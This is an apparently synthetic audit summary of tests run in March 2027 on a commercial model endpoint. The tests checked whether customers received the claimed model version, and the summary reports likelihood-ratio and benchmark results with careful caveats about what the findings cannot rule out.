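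> Between 2 and 16 March 2027, the audit team tested the endpoint "example-model" on the company's developer interface. The team used one declared audit account and three ordinary accounts, and 12 volunteer customers repeated the text comparisons. Everyone ran those comparisons at a temperature of 1, with the default reasoning effort and no system prompt of their own. The team ran the capability tasks from the audit account at the highest reasoning effort. The endpoint's replies changed between 06:00 and 12:00 UTC on 2 March. In the main comparison, the team found no significant difference from its October sample of version A and a clear difference from its January sample of version B. This combined result is about 25 times as probable (plausible range 17 to 35) if the audit account received version A as if it received version B. The ratio does not measure how likely the company's claim is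 to be true. On 400 private tasks, the endpoint scored 9 percentage points below version B (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 13). The findings rule out an unchanged endpoint and are strong evidence against the tested accounts having received version B under a new name. They do not rule out a fine-tuned or lightly quantized copy of version A, or the diversion of a small share of requests to another model. The company could also be using a different model for other customers, for its own staff or for subjects outside the test prompts. The team did not test the endpoint after 16 March. New information, especially from other customers, may change these conclusions.
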